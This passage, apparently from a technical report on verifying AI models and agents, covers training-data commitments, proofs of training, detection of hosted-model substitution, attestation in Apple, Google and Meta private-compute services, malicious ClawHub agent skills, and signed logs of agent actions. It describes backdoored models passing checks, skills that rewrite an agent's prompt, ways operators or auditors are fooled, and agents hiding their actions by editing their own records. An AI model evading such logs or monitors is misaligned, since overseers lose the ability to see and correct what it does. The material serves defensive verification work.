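At the third level, a company could automatically refuse any model trained on a dataset it has banned. This works only if developers report using the dataset. In September 2025, the model-signing library that the coalition recommends was still at the first level, with signed provenance planned for later releases.

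Like Sigstore, the guide recommends signing the model as soon as training ends. It sensibly adds a second signature at release, which would reveal any change made in between. A signature on a poisoned model would be good evidence that the producer released it, so the guide is wrong to suggest that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability".

A bill of materials puts such a description into a standard form, listing the models, datasets and software that went into a system. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency*, a 2026 policy memo, argues that organisations can't manage the risks in their AI supply chains without one. It proposes that customers press for these bills through contracts, purchasing rules and regulation, while suppliers work on tools and standards. File formats already exist, including one from CycloneDX that Liu and Tsai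 cite, but the industry hasn't yet agreed on the minimum a bill should contain.

The minimum matters for poisoning. If a dataset turns out to be poisoned, a company with good bills of materials can search them for every affected model. An entry listing only "web crawl, 2025" would not help anyone find 250 bad pages. A digest of the whole dataset is better because it identifies the exact version the developer used, but an outsider can't use it to look up a single page unless the developer hands over the data.

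### Proving what was in the training data

Developers usually keep their training data secret, for commercial reasons or because it contains personal information. Meiklejohn and colleagues designed a way to answer questions about individual items without revealing the rest of the data. The developer publishes one digest, called a commitment, that fixes the contents of the dataset, and can later prove whether a particular item was in it.

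The method places each item in a Merkle tree, the structure that certificate logs use, at a position that depends on the item's contents:

- **Position = H(VRF(sk, D))**
- **Leaf = H(D, r)**

D is the item, H is a hash function and *r* is a random number chosen for that item. VRF stands for verifiable random function. Only the holder of the secret key *sk* can calculate its output, but the holder can prove to anyone with the matching public key that an output is correct. Each item has exactly one valid position.

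Here is a tree with four items and positions three bits long. Real positions are long enough that two items practically never share one.

```
              root
           /        \
         0            1
       /   \        /   \
     000   011    101   110
```

Suppose a newspaper asks whether the developer trained on a certain article, and the article's position is 011. The developer proves that 011 is the right position, reveals *r* for that item, and supplies the neighbouring digests on the path to the root. The newspaper calculates the leaf from its own copy of the article and checks that the digests lead to the published root.

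If the article's position is 100, the developer proves that the article was absent by showing the node labelled 1, whose only two branches lead to 101 and 110, and proving that this node is in the tree. The node's digest covers the labels of its branches, so the developer can't conceal a third, which means no item is at 100.

The secret key and the random numbers protect the other items. With an ordinary hash, the newspaper could guess that the developer had also used a rival's article, calculate its position, and compare the result with the neighbours revealed in the proof. It can't calculate any position without *sk* or recognise a leaf without *r*.

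In tests using software written for a similar purpose, committing to 100 million items took 96 seconds, and creating or checking a proof took tens of microseconds. Larger sets didn't fit in memory, but Meiklejohn and colleagues expect that storing the tree on disk would allow billions of items or more. Computing time is not the obstacle, since committing to 10 billion items at the same speed would take a little under three hours.

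The proofs cover exact copies only. An article with one comma changed is a different item, so proving that the original was absent doesn't rule out near-copies. The method also can't find unknown poison, because someone has to know which document to check. But once researchers have identified a poisoned page, every developer with a commitment could quickly check whether its models had trained on that exact page.

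A transparency log would strengthen this, because a developer that logs its commitment before training begins can't quietly substitute a cleaner one after the poison is discovered. The user still has to trust that the developer trained on the data it committed to. A dishonest developer could leave the 250 poisoned documents out of the commitment, train on them anyway, and correctly prove that none of them was in the committed set. Spoczynski and Melara point out that existing methods lack an efficient way to tie statements about training data to the resulting model.

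### Linking the data to the model

A developer could supply that link by letting somebody repeat the training. Meiklejohn and colleagues describe a proposal by Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud in which the developer gives a verifier a transcript of the training, meant to show that a particular algorithm, dataset and settings produced the model. The verifier needs to see the whole dataset, so the method would suit a regulator better than the public.

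Repeating all of the training takes about as much computation as the original run. A verifier could instead repeat a random selection of stages, but as with compressed models, a small sample easily misses a small change. Rounding differences between machines can also make an honestly reported result look wrong.

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the secret inputs or making the verifier repeat the work. Here the developer would prove that it knows a dataset matching the published commitment, and that running the stated algorithm on that dataset produces the published model. The verifier can check the proof quickly, but creating it is extremely slow.

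Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, compare the costs of earlier systems with their own.

| What the proof covers | Weights in the model | Time to create the proof | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a simple statistical model | About 1,000 | 10 minutes, after an hour of preparation | 30 seconds |
| Training a simple model with a privacy guarantee | 41,000 | 100 hours | 100 hours |
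| One training step of a small image network | 3.5 million | 5.5 minutes | 0.006 seconds |
| One training step of a larger image network | 10.1 million | 14.7 minutes | 0.13 seconds |
| A finished language model's score on a short text | 1.1 to 1.5 billion | 41 to 59 seconds | Under 0.5 seconds |

The largest network in this comparison with a proof of actual training has 10.1 million weights, less than a thousandth the size of Souly and colleagues' biggest model. Proving 10,000 training steps one after another would take 102 days.

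The system in the last row, by Liang and colleagues, proves how well a finished model performs on a test. The developer first commits to the weights, an auditor then chooses the test text, and the developer proves how well the committed model did on it. This order prevents the developer from adjusting the model to suit the test, and the estimated time rises only to 131 seconds at 13 billion weights. The proof doesn't cover how the weights were produced, so a backdoored model would pass unless the auditor happened to include the trigger in the test text. The times are sums of separate measurements on synthetic numbers, not measurements of complete proofs for real models.

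Proofs for fine-tuning are closer to practical use. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) restricts the problem to adapters, small sets of extra weights that a developer trains while leaving the original model unchanged. Each step took about 17 to 31 seconds to prove, depending on the adapter's size, so 10,000 steps would take two to four days. The final proof was about 4 megabytes. A hospital or bank could plausibly accept that delay for an important model. The user would still have to trust the original model, which might already contain a backdoor.

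Even a perfect proof of training leaves two gaps. It would expose an insider who secretly added documents that were not in the commitment, but it would not detect poisoned data that the developer collected in good faith, because the developer did train on the data it committed to. It would also miss the second kind of backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues describe unless it covered the random numbers used in training. They suggest that the verifier supply these numbers, that the developer prove it drew them fairly, or that several independent servers generate them together. They also warn that such proofs work best when the customer specifies the algorithm. A customer who relies on the developer's expertise has no agreed procedure to check against.

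Trusted hardware may provide the link with less computation. Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest training inside a protected part of a processor, which could calculate the commitment and sign a statement that it was correct. They leave the design to future work and don't estimate the overhead. Users would then have to trust the hardware's manufacturer and the program running inside, instead of the developer's word about which data it used.

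## Hosted models: Apple's Private Cloud Compute

A hosted model runs on the provider's servers, and its users receive only its answers. They can't hash the weights, so they can't check them against a signature or look them up in a log.

This allows model substitution, where the provider serves a different model from the one it names. A smaller model or a compressed copy costs less to run. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that substitution can also have an innocent cause, such as a busy provider sending requests to whichever version has spare capacity. In either case, researchers may unknowingly publish results about the wrong model.

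### Testing a model by its answers

Cai and colleagues tested several ways of detecting substitution from text alone. The simplest is to ask the model what it is. Models usually named their family and developer correctly, but fewer than 5% of questions about size or compression got a reliable answer. A provider can also add a hidden instruction to give another name, which greatly reduced the method's accuracy.

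The researchers then trained classifiers to distinguish the answers of four full-precision models from those of their 8-bit copies. Accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, about what guessing would achieve. The same kind of classifier had earlier told unrelated models apart about 98% of the time, and larger models from smaller ones in the same family about 80% of the time. A third method compares a batch of the provider's answers with a batch from the genuine model. For the smaller models, its detection rate for compressed copies was usually about 5%, the same rate at which it would wrongly flag an honest provider.

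*API-TAIL* (2026), a study from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, takes on a provider that substitutes a cheaper model for only some requests. Honest providers complicate this because they run the same model with different settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. The test separates the two effects in five steps:

1. The auditor sends the provider 200 prompts and collects one answer to each.
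2. She runs her own copy of the named model and calculates each token's surprisal, *s* = −log *p*, where *p* is the probability her copy gave that token. She also calculates *H*, the average surprisal the model would expect at that point, and *σ²*, its variance.
3. She gives each answer a score: **z = Σ(s − H) ÷ √Σσ²**
4. She repeats the calculation at different temperatures and keeps the one that brings the sum of all the scores closest to zero. This removes differences that affect every answer alike.
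5. She counts the answers that still score above 3, and flags the provider if there are too many.

For example, if an answer's tokens have a total excess surprisal of 18 and their variances add up to 25, its score is 18 ÷ √25 = 3.6, which counts as suspicious. To decide how many suspicious answers are too many, the auditor generates answers from the genuine model under 16 to 19 plausible settings. She sets the threshold so that the genuine model would be flagged no more than about 5% of the time under any of them.

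The researchers collected 143,955 answers. The test wrongly flagged each of 26 apparently honest services at most 6.9% of the time. When a cheaper model answered 10% of requests, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and request type. An adapted version of the batch comparison that Cai and colleagues used detected none of the main substitutes in the trials with short answers. Each audit cost less than $0.16 in fees and took two to eight minutes on a GPU.

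The results varied with the substitute. These are the detection rates for a service that claims to run Qwen3.8-27B, using 200 ordinary requests:

| Substitute | 5% of requests | 10% of requests | 25% of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Qwen release, from an outside provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Previous Qwen release, from the developer's platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Smaller model from the same family | 69% | 99% | 100% |
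| DeepSeek model | 94% | 100% | 100% |

The first two rows involve the same older model, which the two services presumably run with different settings. A dishonest provider could look for settings that hide a substitute equally well. Doubling the number of requests to 400 did not help in the second row.

The researchers simulated all the substitution by mixing real answers from the substitutes with answers from their own copy of the named model, so the study doesn't show how often providers cheat. They also judged the 26 services honest from documentation and a brief test, without seeing the servers. The method treats 8-bit copies as legitimate. It also requires the named model's weights, so outsiders can't use it when only the provider has them.

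A provider that recognises an audit can defeat any such test by sending the auditor's prompts to the genuine model. Cai and colleagues found stronger evidence in log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each token, but four of the 11 providers they listed in March 2025 didn't supply them. People using a finished product can check even less. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that they typically can't control the sampling settings or see any internal records.

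### How an iPhone chooses a server

Remote attestation takes a different approach, in which the server's hardware signs a statement of which software it is running. Apple has used it since 2024 in Private Cloud Compute, the service that handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. The purpose is privacy: nobody but the user, including Apple's own staff, should be able to read a request. To enforce this, the user's device checks each server's software before sending anything. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the process:

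1. Apple prepares a software release and publishes its measurements, which are digests of all the code, in a public append-only log.
2. When a server starts, it accepts only code that Apple has signed and approved for that server. The Secure Enclave, a protected processor inside Apple's chip, loads the list of permitted code, and nobody can add to the list while the server is running.
3. The server produces an attestation containing its measurements. It also has a certificate from Apple confirming that its hardware passed inspection.
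4. The user's device receives a short list of available servers. It checks their certificates and looks for their measurements in the log.
5. The device encrypts the request so that only the servers that passed can decrypt it.
6. A server answers the request and then deletes it.

Suppose Apple has logged a release with measurement *m*, and an intruder alters one server's software so that it copies every request. The altered server's measurement, *m′*, isn't in the log, so no device will encrypt a request to that server. To get around this, the intruder would have to make the hardware sign a false statement, or find a flaw in the approved software and exploit it while the server is running.

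Unlike a signature check on a downloaded model, this check happens automatically, and a server that fails it can't read the request.

### What the log adds to attestation

Attestation identifies the software on a server, but somebody still has to decide which software is acceptable. If iPhones accepted anything that Apple had signed, a rogue employee or a government order could lead to a version that recorded one person's requests. The server would accurately attest to running that version, the target's phone would accept it, and nobody else would know it existed.

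Devices send requests only to releases in the log, so the special version would need a public entry before it could receive any. Anyone reading the log could see an unexplained release, and Apple would have to publish the software or break its promise to publish it.

Apple also makes it hard for an attacker to send a particular person's requests to a chosen server. An outside company relays each request to hide the user's IP address, and the request carries a single-use credential that doesn't identify the user, so the system that suggests servers cannot identify who sent it. To be confident of reaching one person, an attacker would have to install the special version on many servers, which would make discovery more likely.

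The protection is weaker if Apple can show different people different logs. Apple runs the log itself, and its overview doesn't mention an outside witness, so the overview doesn't rule out a split view, in which only the target's phone receives the log with the extra entry.

### Code, weights and the 90-day wait

Apple promises to log the measurements of "all code" that runs on the servers, but it is less explicit about weights. The overview says model files have the same integrity protection as code, which should stop an intruder from altering them unnoticed on a server, but it doesn't say that the log lists them.

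Later descriptions leave it unclear whether the log covers the model's weights. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, which opened the system to outside researchers in October 2024, offers them "demonstration models" to run. Apple's current security guide has a chapter on settings and files that Apple can distribute to servers after they start, according to the contents page reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' documents. If the weights are among these files and the log doesn't cover them, Apple could replace the model without creating a new entry.

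Researchers can examine the code much more thoroughly:

| What Apple publishes | When |
|---|---|
| Measurements of each release | Before any device will use it |
| The software images | Within 90 days of the log entry, or sooner if a related software update comes out |
| Source code for some security-critical parts | Periodically |
| Tools for running and modifying a release on a Mac | Since October 2024 |

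Apple's tools let researchers list every release, check the log's consistency and run the server software in a virtual machine. The company offers up to $1 million for the most serious flaws and $100,000 for a way to run code that the attestation doesn't cover.

Because of the delay, a harmful release could handle requests for almost three months before outsiders could read its code. Until then they have only its digest, though the digest prevents Apple from later publishing a cleaned-up version of the code instead.

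The images are also compiled programs, which are harder to understand than source code. *OpenPcc* (2026), which compares several private AI services and proposes another, objects that Apple publishes too little of its source code and build process for anyone to rebuild the images. A researcher can confirm which program is running but, unlike Debian's rebuilders, can't trace it to its source code.

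### The expansion to Google Cloud

In June 2026, Apple announced that Private Cloud Compute would also run in Google's data centres, on Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple still decides which software the servers may run, and its devices trust only that software.

The expansion adds a second append-only record, which lists every piece of Google Cloud hardware in the system. This should make it difficult to slip in a tampered machine. For any component that could leak users' data if compromised, the attestation also depends on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. A root of trust is the hardware or key on which all later checks depend. With two vendors involved, a key stolen from one should not be enough to fake an attestation.

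Apple said that it would introduce these protections gradually during a preview over the summer. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), writing for Google in the week of the announcement, said that the platform already met Apple's security and transparency goals. Apple's more cautious description is probably more accurate for June.

The service now also handles more kinds of tasks, which gives researchers more code to inspect. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) dates an update of the security guide to 7 July. The new contents page lists AI agents that use tools on several servers, image generation, and the analysis of home-security video. One agent keeps what the guide calls "bounded cross-request state", meaning it retains a limited amount of information from one request to the next. Apple promised in 2024 to retain nothing after returning each response, so this seems to relax the original rule,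 at least for conversations.

### Google's and Meta's systems

Google and Meta have built similar services, but they divide the work of checking differently.

| System | Who makes the main chips | Who runs the log | Does the log cover weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Apple, joined by Intel and NVIDIA in 2026 | Apple | Not stated |
| Google's Private AI Compute | Google and AMD | Google | Not stated |
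| Meta's Private Processing | AMD and NVIDIA | Cloudflare | Yes |

Google hired the security company NCC Group to review Private AI Compute, which runs some of the AI features on its Pixel phones. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google publishes the digests of its server programs before they handle any requests. But the phone relies on a central Google service to check the attestation and authorise the server, rather than comparing the server's measurements with the published digests itself.

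At the time of the review, only Google and auditors with access to its internal systems could verify the servers. The procedure for auditors also didn't cover how to confirm that the signing keys were Google's, so a program signed with an attacker's key could have passed. The procedure referred to entries in Rekor, Sigstore's public log, but the sample data omitted the check that those entries existed. Anderson and colleagues concluded that the system protects users well against a rogue employee but not against Google acting as a whole. Google planned to let outside experts inspect the attestations in later releases.

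Meta's system handles private AI requests in WhatsApp, such as summarising unread messages. *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026) explains that the user's device compares the server's measurements with a log run by Cloudflare. Meta would therefore need Cloudflare's help to hide an entry from everyone but its target. This means users must trust Cloudflare, and an outside review listed this reliance on one honest party among its findings.

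Meta's log covers model weights as well as programs. According to PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box*, it also covers system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives a model. Logging prompts is useful because a new prompt can change a model's behaviour without altering any weights. The log marks both models and prompts as private, which presumably means outsiders can see when one changes but can't examine it.

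The outside review came from Trail of Bits. Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*, reported 28 problems, eight of them serious. Meta fully fixed six of the eight and partly fixed the other two. Several of the 28 affected the integrity of models:

- The digests of private files didn't record how the files were arranged, so the same digest could fit more than one arrangement. Meta fixed this.
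- The check of private files against the log could fail without any warning.
- The servers loaded models from pickle files, which can contain code.
- The programs running the models didn't verify the GPU's attestation. Meta's current description says that a server now makes this check as it starts, and shuts down if the check fails.

Measuring a program may not be enough if it loads files that nobody has measured, such as pickle files. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) describes an attack called Sleepy Pickles, which swaps a model's weights while the model is loading. Checking the file against a logged digest before opening it would catch a malicious substitute for the approved file.

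### Who checks Apple

For its original servers, Apple makes the chips, certifies them, runs the log and writes the checking software on users' devices. *OpenPcc* argues that the company running a service shouldn't also vouch for it. It makes the same criticism of Google, although its comparison table inconsistently gives Google full marks for separating the two roles. Anderson and colleagues' description of Google's chips supports the criticism.

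An independent observer monitors the inspection of new servers, and Apple has commissioned an independent examination of the controls over preparing them for use. The expansion to Google Cloud adds hardware from other vendors. These measures make it harder for one employee or supplier to subvert the system secretly, but they wouldn't prevent Apple from releasing an iPhone update that skipped the check. Researchers could discover such an update by examining it, and Apple has published source code for the part of the device's software that enforces the check.

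Cryptography could in principle remove the need to trust the hardware by letting a server compute on data that stays encrypted. *OpenPcc* reports that one such system, THOR, produces about 0.2 tokens per second. At that speed, a 400-token answer would take more than half an hour. For now, users of large models have to trust some chip maker, but that chip maker doesn't have to be the company that runs the service. *OpenPcc* demonstrates this with a prototype that runs an 8-billion-weight model on Intel and NVIDIA hardware. The prototype's own checks added less than 10% to the GPU's computing time for each request, not counting the overhead of the hardware's built-in protections.

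Publishing software is of little use if few people inspect it, and Apple's posts give no figure for how many do. A thorough inspection takes a lot of work. Hess and colleagues took 12 engineer-weeks to inspect Meta's system with full access to the source code, and NCC Group used 100 person-days on Google's. A volunteer studying Apple's compiled programs would have a harder task and would need to repeat it for every new release. Apple could argue that one person is enough to raise the alarm and that its rewards give people a reason to look. In 2024, Trail of Bits judged the design "far better than many other existing designs", but that opinion does not cover each release.

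Researchers published physical attacks on trusted hardware in 2025, and Hess and colleagues warn that someone with physical access may be able to compromise particular processors. A stolen attestation key would be especially damaging because its holder could run any software and claim to be running a logged release. Apple photographs the components of each server in high resolution before sealing it and fits a switch that detects tampering. Each user's device also encrypts its request for only a few servers, so one compromised server could read only a small share of requests. Hess and colleagues found that Meta's system would accept a genuine AMD processor that wasn't Meta's. According to PPC Land, Meta's log now also lists the identities of authorised machines.

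### What the system proves about integrity

A successful check is good evidence that a request went to a genuine server running a release that Apple had logged. If the hardware is sound, it rules out most ways of altering the code between its release and its use. It also means Apple can't secretly give one person different code unless it can show that person a different log.

The user learns much less about the model from this check. Her Apple device specifies a model in its request, and the approved software is supposed to use it. But she can't confirm which version answered unless the attestation or the log identifies the weights. A backdoor already in the model when Apple approved it would also pass this check, as it would pass a signature check.

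The same design could largely solve model substitution if providers extended it to the weights. Suppose a company sells access to an open model whose developer has signed a weights file with digest *d*. The company's servers could include the digest of the weights they load in their attestations, and the customer's program could refuse any server that didn't report *d*. An 8-bit copy would have a different digest, so this check would expose the substitution that Cai and colleagues' classifiers could not detect. Someone would still have to read the server software to confirm that it sent every request to those weights.

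If a model's weights are secret, the customer has no published digest to compare. She could still see whether the provider had changed the model since last week, and two customers could confirm that they were getting the same model.

Cai and colleagues consider trusted hardware a promising way to prove which model is running, but providers have to adopt it, and a provider that profits from substituting another model has little reason to. Customers who buy in bulk could insist on it. Audits that test a model's outputs would still be useful for everyone else, at least for open models, because such audits don't need the provider's cooperation.

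## Agents: signed tools and records of actions

An AI agent is a model connected to software that lets it act, for example by reading files, sending email or running commands. Verifying the model's weights reveals little about what the agent will do, because much of its behaviour depends on its standing instructions, the tools it can call, its memory of earlier work and the other agents it consults. Many agents also use skills, which are add-on packages of written instructions and scripts for a particular job. Someone can change any of these without changing the digest of the weights.

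### What would have to be signed

Suppose a company tests and approves an agent that handles invoices, and later wants to check that the agent now running is the one it approved. It would need a signed list covering at least these parts:

| Part | How it can change | What the list should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The provider switches versions | Digest of the weights, or an attestation if the model is hosted |
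| Agent software | An update | Digest of the program and its settings |
| Instructions | Someone edits a line | Digest of the full text |
| Tools | The tool's operator changes its code or description | Operator's identity, description, permissions and, where possible, digest of the code |
| Skills | An update, or new content from a website the skill reads | Digest of every file, and the addresses it may contact |
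| Memory | The agent adds to it as it works | Digest at approval, then a record of each change |
| Other agents | Their owners update them | Their identities and their own signed lists |

An agent's memory can't have a fixed digest, because the agent is supposed to write to it. After a month's work, the company would be running the approved agent with memory changes that nobody had approved.

One signature should cover the whole list, because parts that are safe separately can be dangerous together. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) raises this problem for skills that share data or extend each other's abilities. For example, an agent with one skill that reads customer files and another that posts to the web could leak the files.

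*InterSAGE* (2026) proposes a protocol for agents that work with one another. Each skill and tool would have a signed credential, tied to the agent's identity, that other agents could check. The paper concludes that an agent then "cannot advertise capabilities it does not possess", but a valid credential shows only that its issuer vouched for the skill, which may still fail or do harm.

For investigations, the company also needs to know which parts the agent used. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) proposes a bill of materials for each run that separates the skills the agent activated from those only installed, and gives their versions.

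A check made when the agent starts can soon be out of date. *MalSkillBench* (2026), a collection of malicious skills for testing scanners, describes two that redefined the agent's purpose. The skills described the agent as an autonomous being that "expands, adapts, and evolves", and a helper script rewrote its prompt. A digest of the instructions would reveal the edit only if the software recalculated the digest after the script ran.

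### Malicious skills on ClawHub

OpenClaw is an AI agent that people run on their own computers, often with access to their files, accounts and command line. Its users get skills from a public marketplace called ClawHub. Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026) describes how an OpenClaw agent and a human researcher audited all 2,857 skills there. The researcher checked every finding. They found 341 malicious skills, about 12% of the total. By 16 February the count had risen to 824, and the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills.

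Most of the malicious skills looked useful but told the user or the agent to first install another program, which stole passwords and other credentials. *MalSkillBench* found a fake requirement of this kind in 607 of 703 malicious skills. Infosecurity Magazine's *Hundreds of Malicious Crypto Trading Add-Ons Found in Moltbot/OpenClaw* reports that one publisher's malicious skills had almost 7,000 downloads, though the number of victims is unknown.

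According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), publishing a skill required only one file of instructions and an account more than a week old, and nobody verified the publisher's identity. A wider count attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677.

As with the fake models on Hugging Face, signatures alone would have stopped few of these skills, mainly the 29 whose names imitated ClawHub's own program. A log of new skills would have helped investigators more than users. Once someone had identified one malicious skill from the largest account, investigators could have found the other 676 by searching the log for its publisher.

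The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system* reports that the ClawHub marketplace responded by checking every new skill with VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, and rechecking active ones daily. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, still found five malicious skills between February and May that ClawHub had not blocked. One hid its harmful command in a file with 22 megabytes of padding, more than many scanners will read.

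Another of the five skills gave financial advice from a list of about 60 products, with links that earned its publisher a commission. The product list was on a website outside ClawHub, so the publisher could change the agent's recommendations without altering the skill or its digest. The same problem arose with the fake copy of Privacy Filter. The signed list therefore needs to limit the addresses a skill may contact.

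*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes treating even a signed skill as untrusted code. A person would have to approve every irreversible action by an unverified skill, but a verified skill would need approval only for actions outside its declared permissions. This is sensible but depends on accurate declarations. A separate Unit 42 analysis found that most skills behaved differently from their descriptions, usually because of careless documentation, so strict enforcement would also interrupt many legitimate skills.

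In March 2026, *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* listed a signing system modelled on Sigstore, with a public log of new skills, as future work.

### Signing each tool request

Another approach is to check what the agent tries to do with its tools. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues, January 2026, since revised) proposes this for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to outside tools. MCP doesn't require anyone to authenticate a tool request before the tool runs. The proposal adds a layer between the model and its tools that turns each request into a signed manifest. This manifest describes a single request, unlike Sigstore's, which lists the files in a model.

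Suppose a user asks an agent to look for suspicious payments in a transaction log. The layer then works in six steps:

1. **Create the manifest.** The layer writes down *M* = (*Mᵤ*, *Mₘ*, *τ*). *Mᵤ* is what the user asked for, *Mₘ* holds technical details such as the tool's name and the access it needs, and *τ* is the time. A fixed format ensures that identical requests have identical digests.
2. **Check the rules and sign.** One rule might check that the tool may read transactions, and another that the request is recent. If every rule passes, a protected hardware module signs the digest. If any rule fails, the request goes no further.
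3. **Verify.** The layer checks the signature before the tool runs.
4. **Log.** It adds the manifest, the signature and the time to an append-only log.
5. **Export evidence.** After the tool has run, the layer sends an auditor the log's current root, a digest of the tool's output, and the time that execution and verification took.
6. **Collect measurements.** It tracks delays and errors.

The manifest includes the time to prevent replay, in which an attacker captures a genuine request and sends it again later. Jamshidi and colleagues calculate that the risk is at most *ε* ÷ *T*, where *T* is how long a request stays valid and *ε* is the uncertainty in timing. Doubling *T* halves this maximum, but in practice it would give an attacker twice as long to reuse a captured request, unless the layer also kept a record of the requests it had already accepted.

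### What the experiments found

Jamshidi and colleagues tested batches of 100 to 50,000 synthetic requests with three language models, and mixed in expired, altered and unauthorised ones. In four simulated settings, including healthcare and finance, the layer rejected 98.7% to 99.4% of the bad requests. Verification took an average of 3.8 to 4.8 milliseconds. The researchers then switched off one part of the system at a time:

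| Configuration | Bad requests accepted | Replays detected | Completeness of audit evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on | 0.8% | 99.1% | 99.5% |
| No signatures | 18.7% | 61.3% | 74.1% |
| No check on age | 11.4% | 22.8% | 96.0% |
| No log | 1.9% | 98.5% | 42.3% |
| No fixed format | 6.7% | 95.2% | 91.1% |

The log did little to block bad requests, since the layer logs a request only after accepting it. It mainly affected what evidence was available afterwards.

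About 13 in every 1,000 attempts to exceed the permitted access succeeded, although a rule that limits access should work every time, and the paper doesn't explain why. About a fifth of verifications failed at every batch size. Jamshidi and colleagues attribute much of this to delays in synchronising notices that a signing key was no longer valid. In the largest batch, one key accounted for more than 80% of use, which would make it especially valuable to a thief.

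The experiment is also hard to repeat because the paper's list of settings still has placeholder text where the hash function, the signature scheme and the number of runs should be.

The system would not have kept ClawHub's malicious skills off users' computers, because it signs the request to use a tool, not the tool's code. If someone replaced the program behind an approved tool's name, requests to it would still pass. Jamshidi and colleagues exclude such supply-chain attacks from their study. The system might have limited the damage by refusing an agent's request to run a downloaded program, but not if the user ran the program by hand.

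Adding a digest of the tool's code to each manifest would help with tools that run on the company's own machines, but a tool on someone else's server would need remote attestation.

### Who holds the log's root

Jamshidi and colleagues send each root to an auditor they assume is honest, and they exclude insider attacks. If the auditor were another department of the same company, an insider with access to both could rebuild the log and replace the saved roots. The design has no independent witnesses to prevent this.

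The paper also defines the root in two incompatible ways. The first definition is the root of a Merkle tree, where an inclusion proof for a log of 50,000 entries needs at most 16 digests. The second hashes each new entry together with the previous root, which produces a chain. Proving that the first of 50,000 entries is in the chain would require the digests of all 49,999 later entries.

The log does not record rejected requests. An investigator would want to see them, because a sudden run of rejections could be the first sign that someone had taken control of an agent.

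### Two drafts for recording what agents do

Two 2026 drafts submitted to the IETF propose recording more of an agent's work than just its tool requests. Both are individual proposals, not IETF standards. Such drafts expire after six months unless renewed, and the IETF asks people to cite them only as work in progress.

*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) defines a file format for recording an agent's session. The first version came out in February and a revision on 31 August. Each entry has a type, such as a user's message, the model's answer, a tool call, the tool's result or the model's written reasoning. The record can also identify the model's version and the lines of code that the agent wrote. Whoever makes the record signs it and can register it in a SCITT log.

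*Verifiable AI Provenance Framework (VAP)* (Kamimura, 2026) sets out what records of automated decisions should prove to an outsider and how existing IETF technology could help, but it doesn't define a format. The current draft dates from July and covers trading algorithms and medical systems as well as agents. Kamimura suggests regularly publishing a log's root somewhere the operator doesn't control, such as a timestamping service or a public blockchain. Jamshidi and colleagues rely on one auditor to keep the roots, which this would make unnecessary.

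### Unaltered, complete and true

In slides for an IETF meeting, Birkholz and colleagues advertise "cryptographic proof that recorded = actual behavior". This is an overstatement because it combines three claims that need different evidence. Suppose an agent reads an invoice, emails a copy to an outside address and pays £5,000.

| Claim | How it could be false | What could reveal the problem |
|---|---|---|
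| Nobody altered the record later | The operator changes £5,000 to £500 a week afterwards | The record no longer matches the saved root |
| The record is complete | The operator never records the email | The mail server's own records show a message with no matching entry |
| The record was true when written | The recording software enters the wrong address | The mail server's records show a different address |

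A log secures the first claim, provided that someone independent has kept the root.

It can help with the second. Kamimura points out that many systems can show that nobody has altered the entries but not that none are missing, and proposes inclusion and consistency proofs, backed by numbered records. The proofs expose the removal of an entry that was already in the log, and a gap in the numbers can reveal a record that never arrived. But if the operator never creates a record of the email, the numbers will show no gap.

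Jamshidi and colleagues make a similar mistake when they calculate that a validly signed request is almost certain to be in the log because forging a signature is so difficult. Their layer signs each request before logging it, so a dishonest operator could sign a request and never log it. In another example, they give each audit a 90% chance of noticing a problem, so the probability that ten audits all miss it is only 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. That holds only if the audits are independent, and ten audits of the log could all miss a problem for the same reason if the entry isn't there.

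*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* sets a better test by requiring an agent's observable effects to match the approved and executed actions in the log one to one. The email in the example has no log entry, so the record fails. Applying this test requires evidence from outside the agent, such as the bank's and the mail server's records. A stricter system could have the bank refuse any payment that arrives without proof of a log entry, much as browsers refuse certificates without signed timestamps. The bank would have to agree to make this check.

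The third claim depends on the program that writes the record. Birkholz and colleagues want their format to work with remote attestation, which could show which recording program was running. The program also needs to run where the agent can't alter it, since an agent that can edit its own records can hide what it did. The agents that broke into Hugging Face spent part of their last day cleaning up after themselves.

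The model's written reasoning is the hardest part to verify because, as Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge, it may differ from the reasoning that produced the action, even if the recording software copies it perfectly.

### Privacy and storage

A full record of an agent's work may contain customers' messages, medical details or passwords, and nobody can delete an entry from an append-only log without detection. The operator can instead keep the records in private storage and log only their digests. As with commitments to training data, it should add a secret random number to each record before hashing it, so that nobody can confirm a guess about the record's contents.

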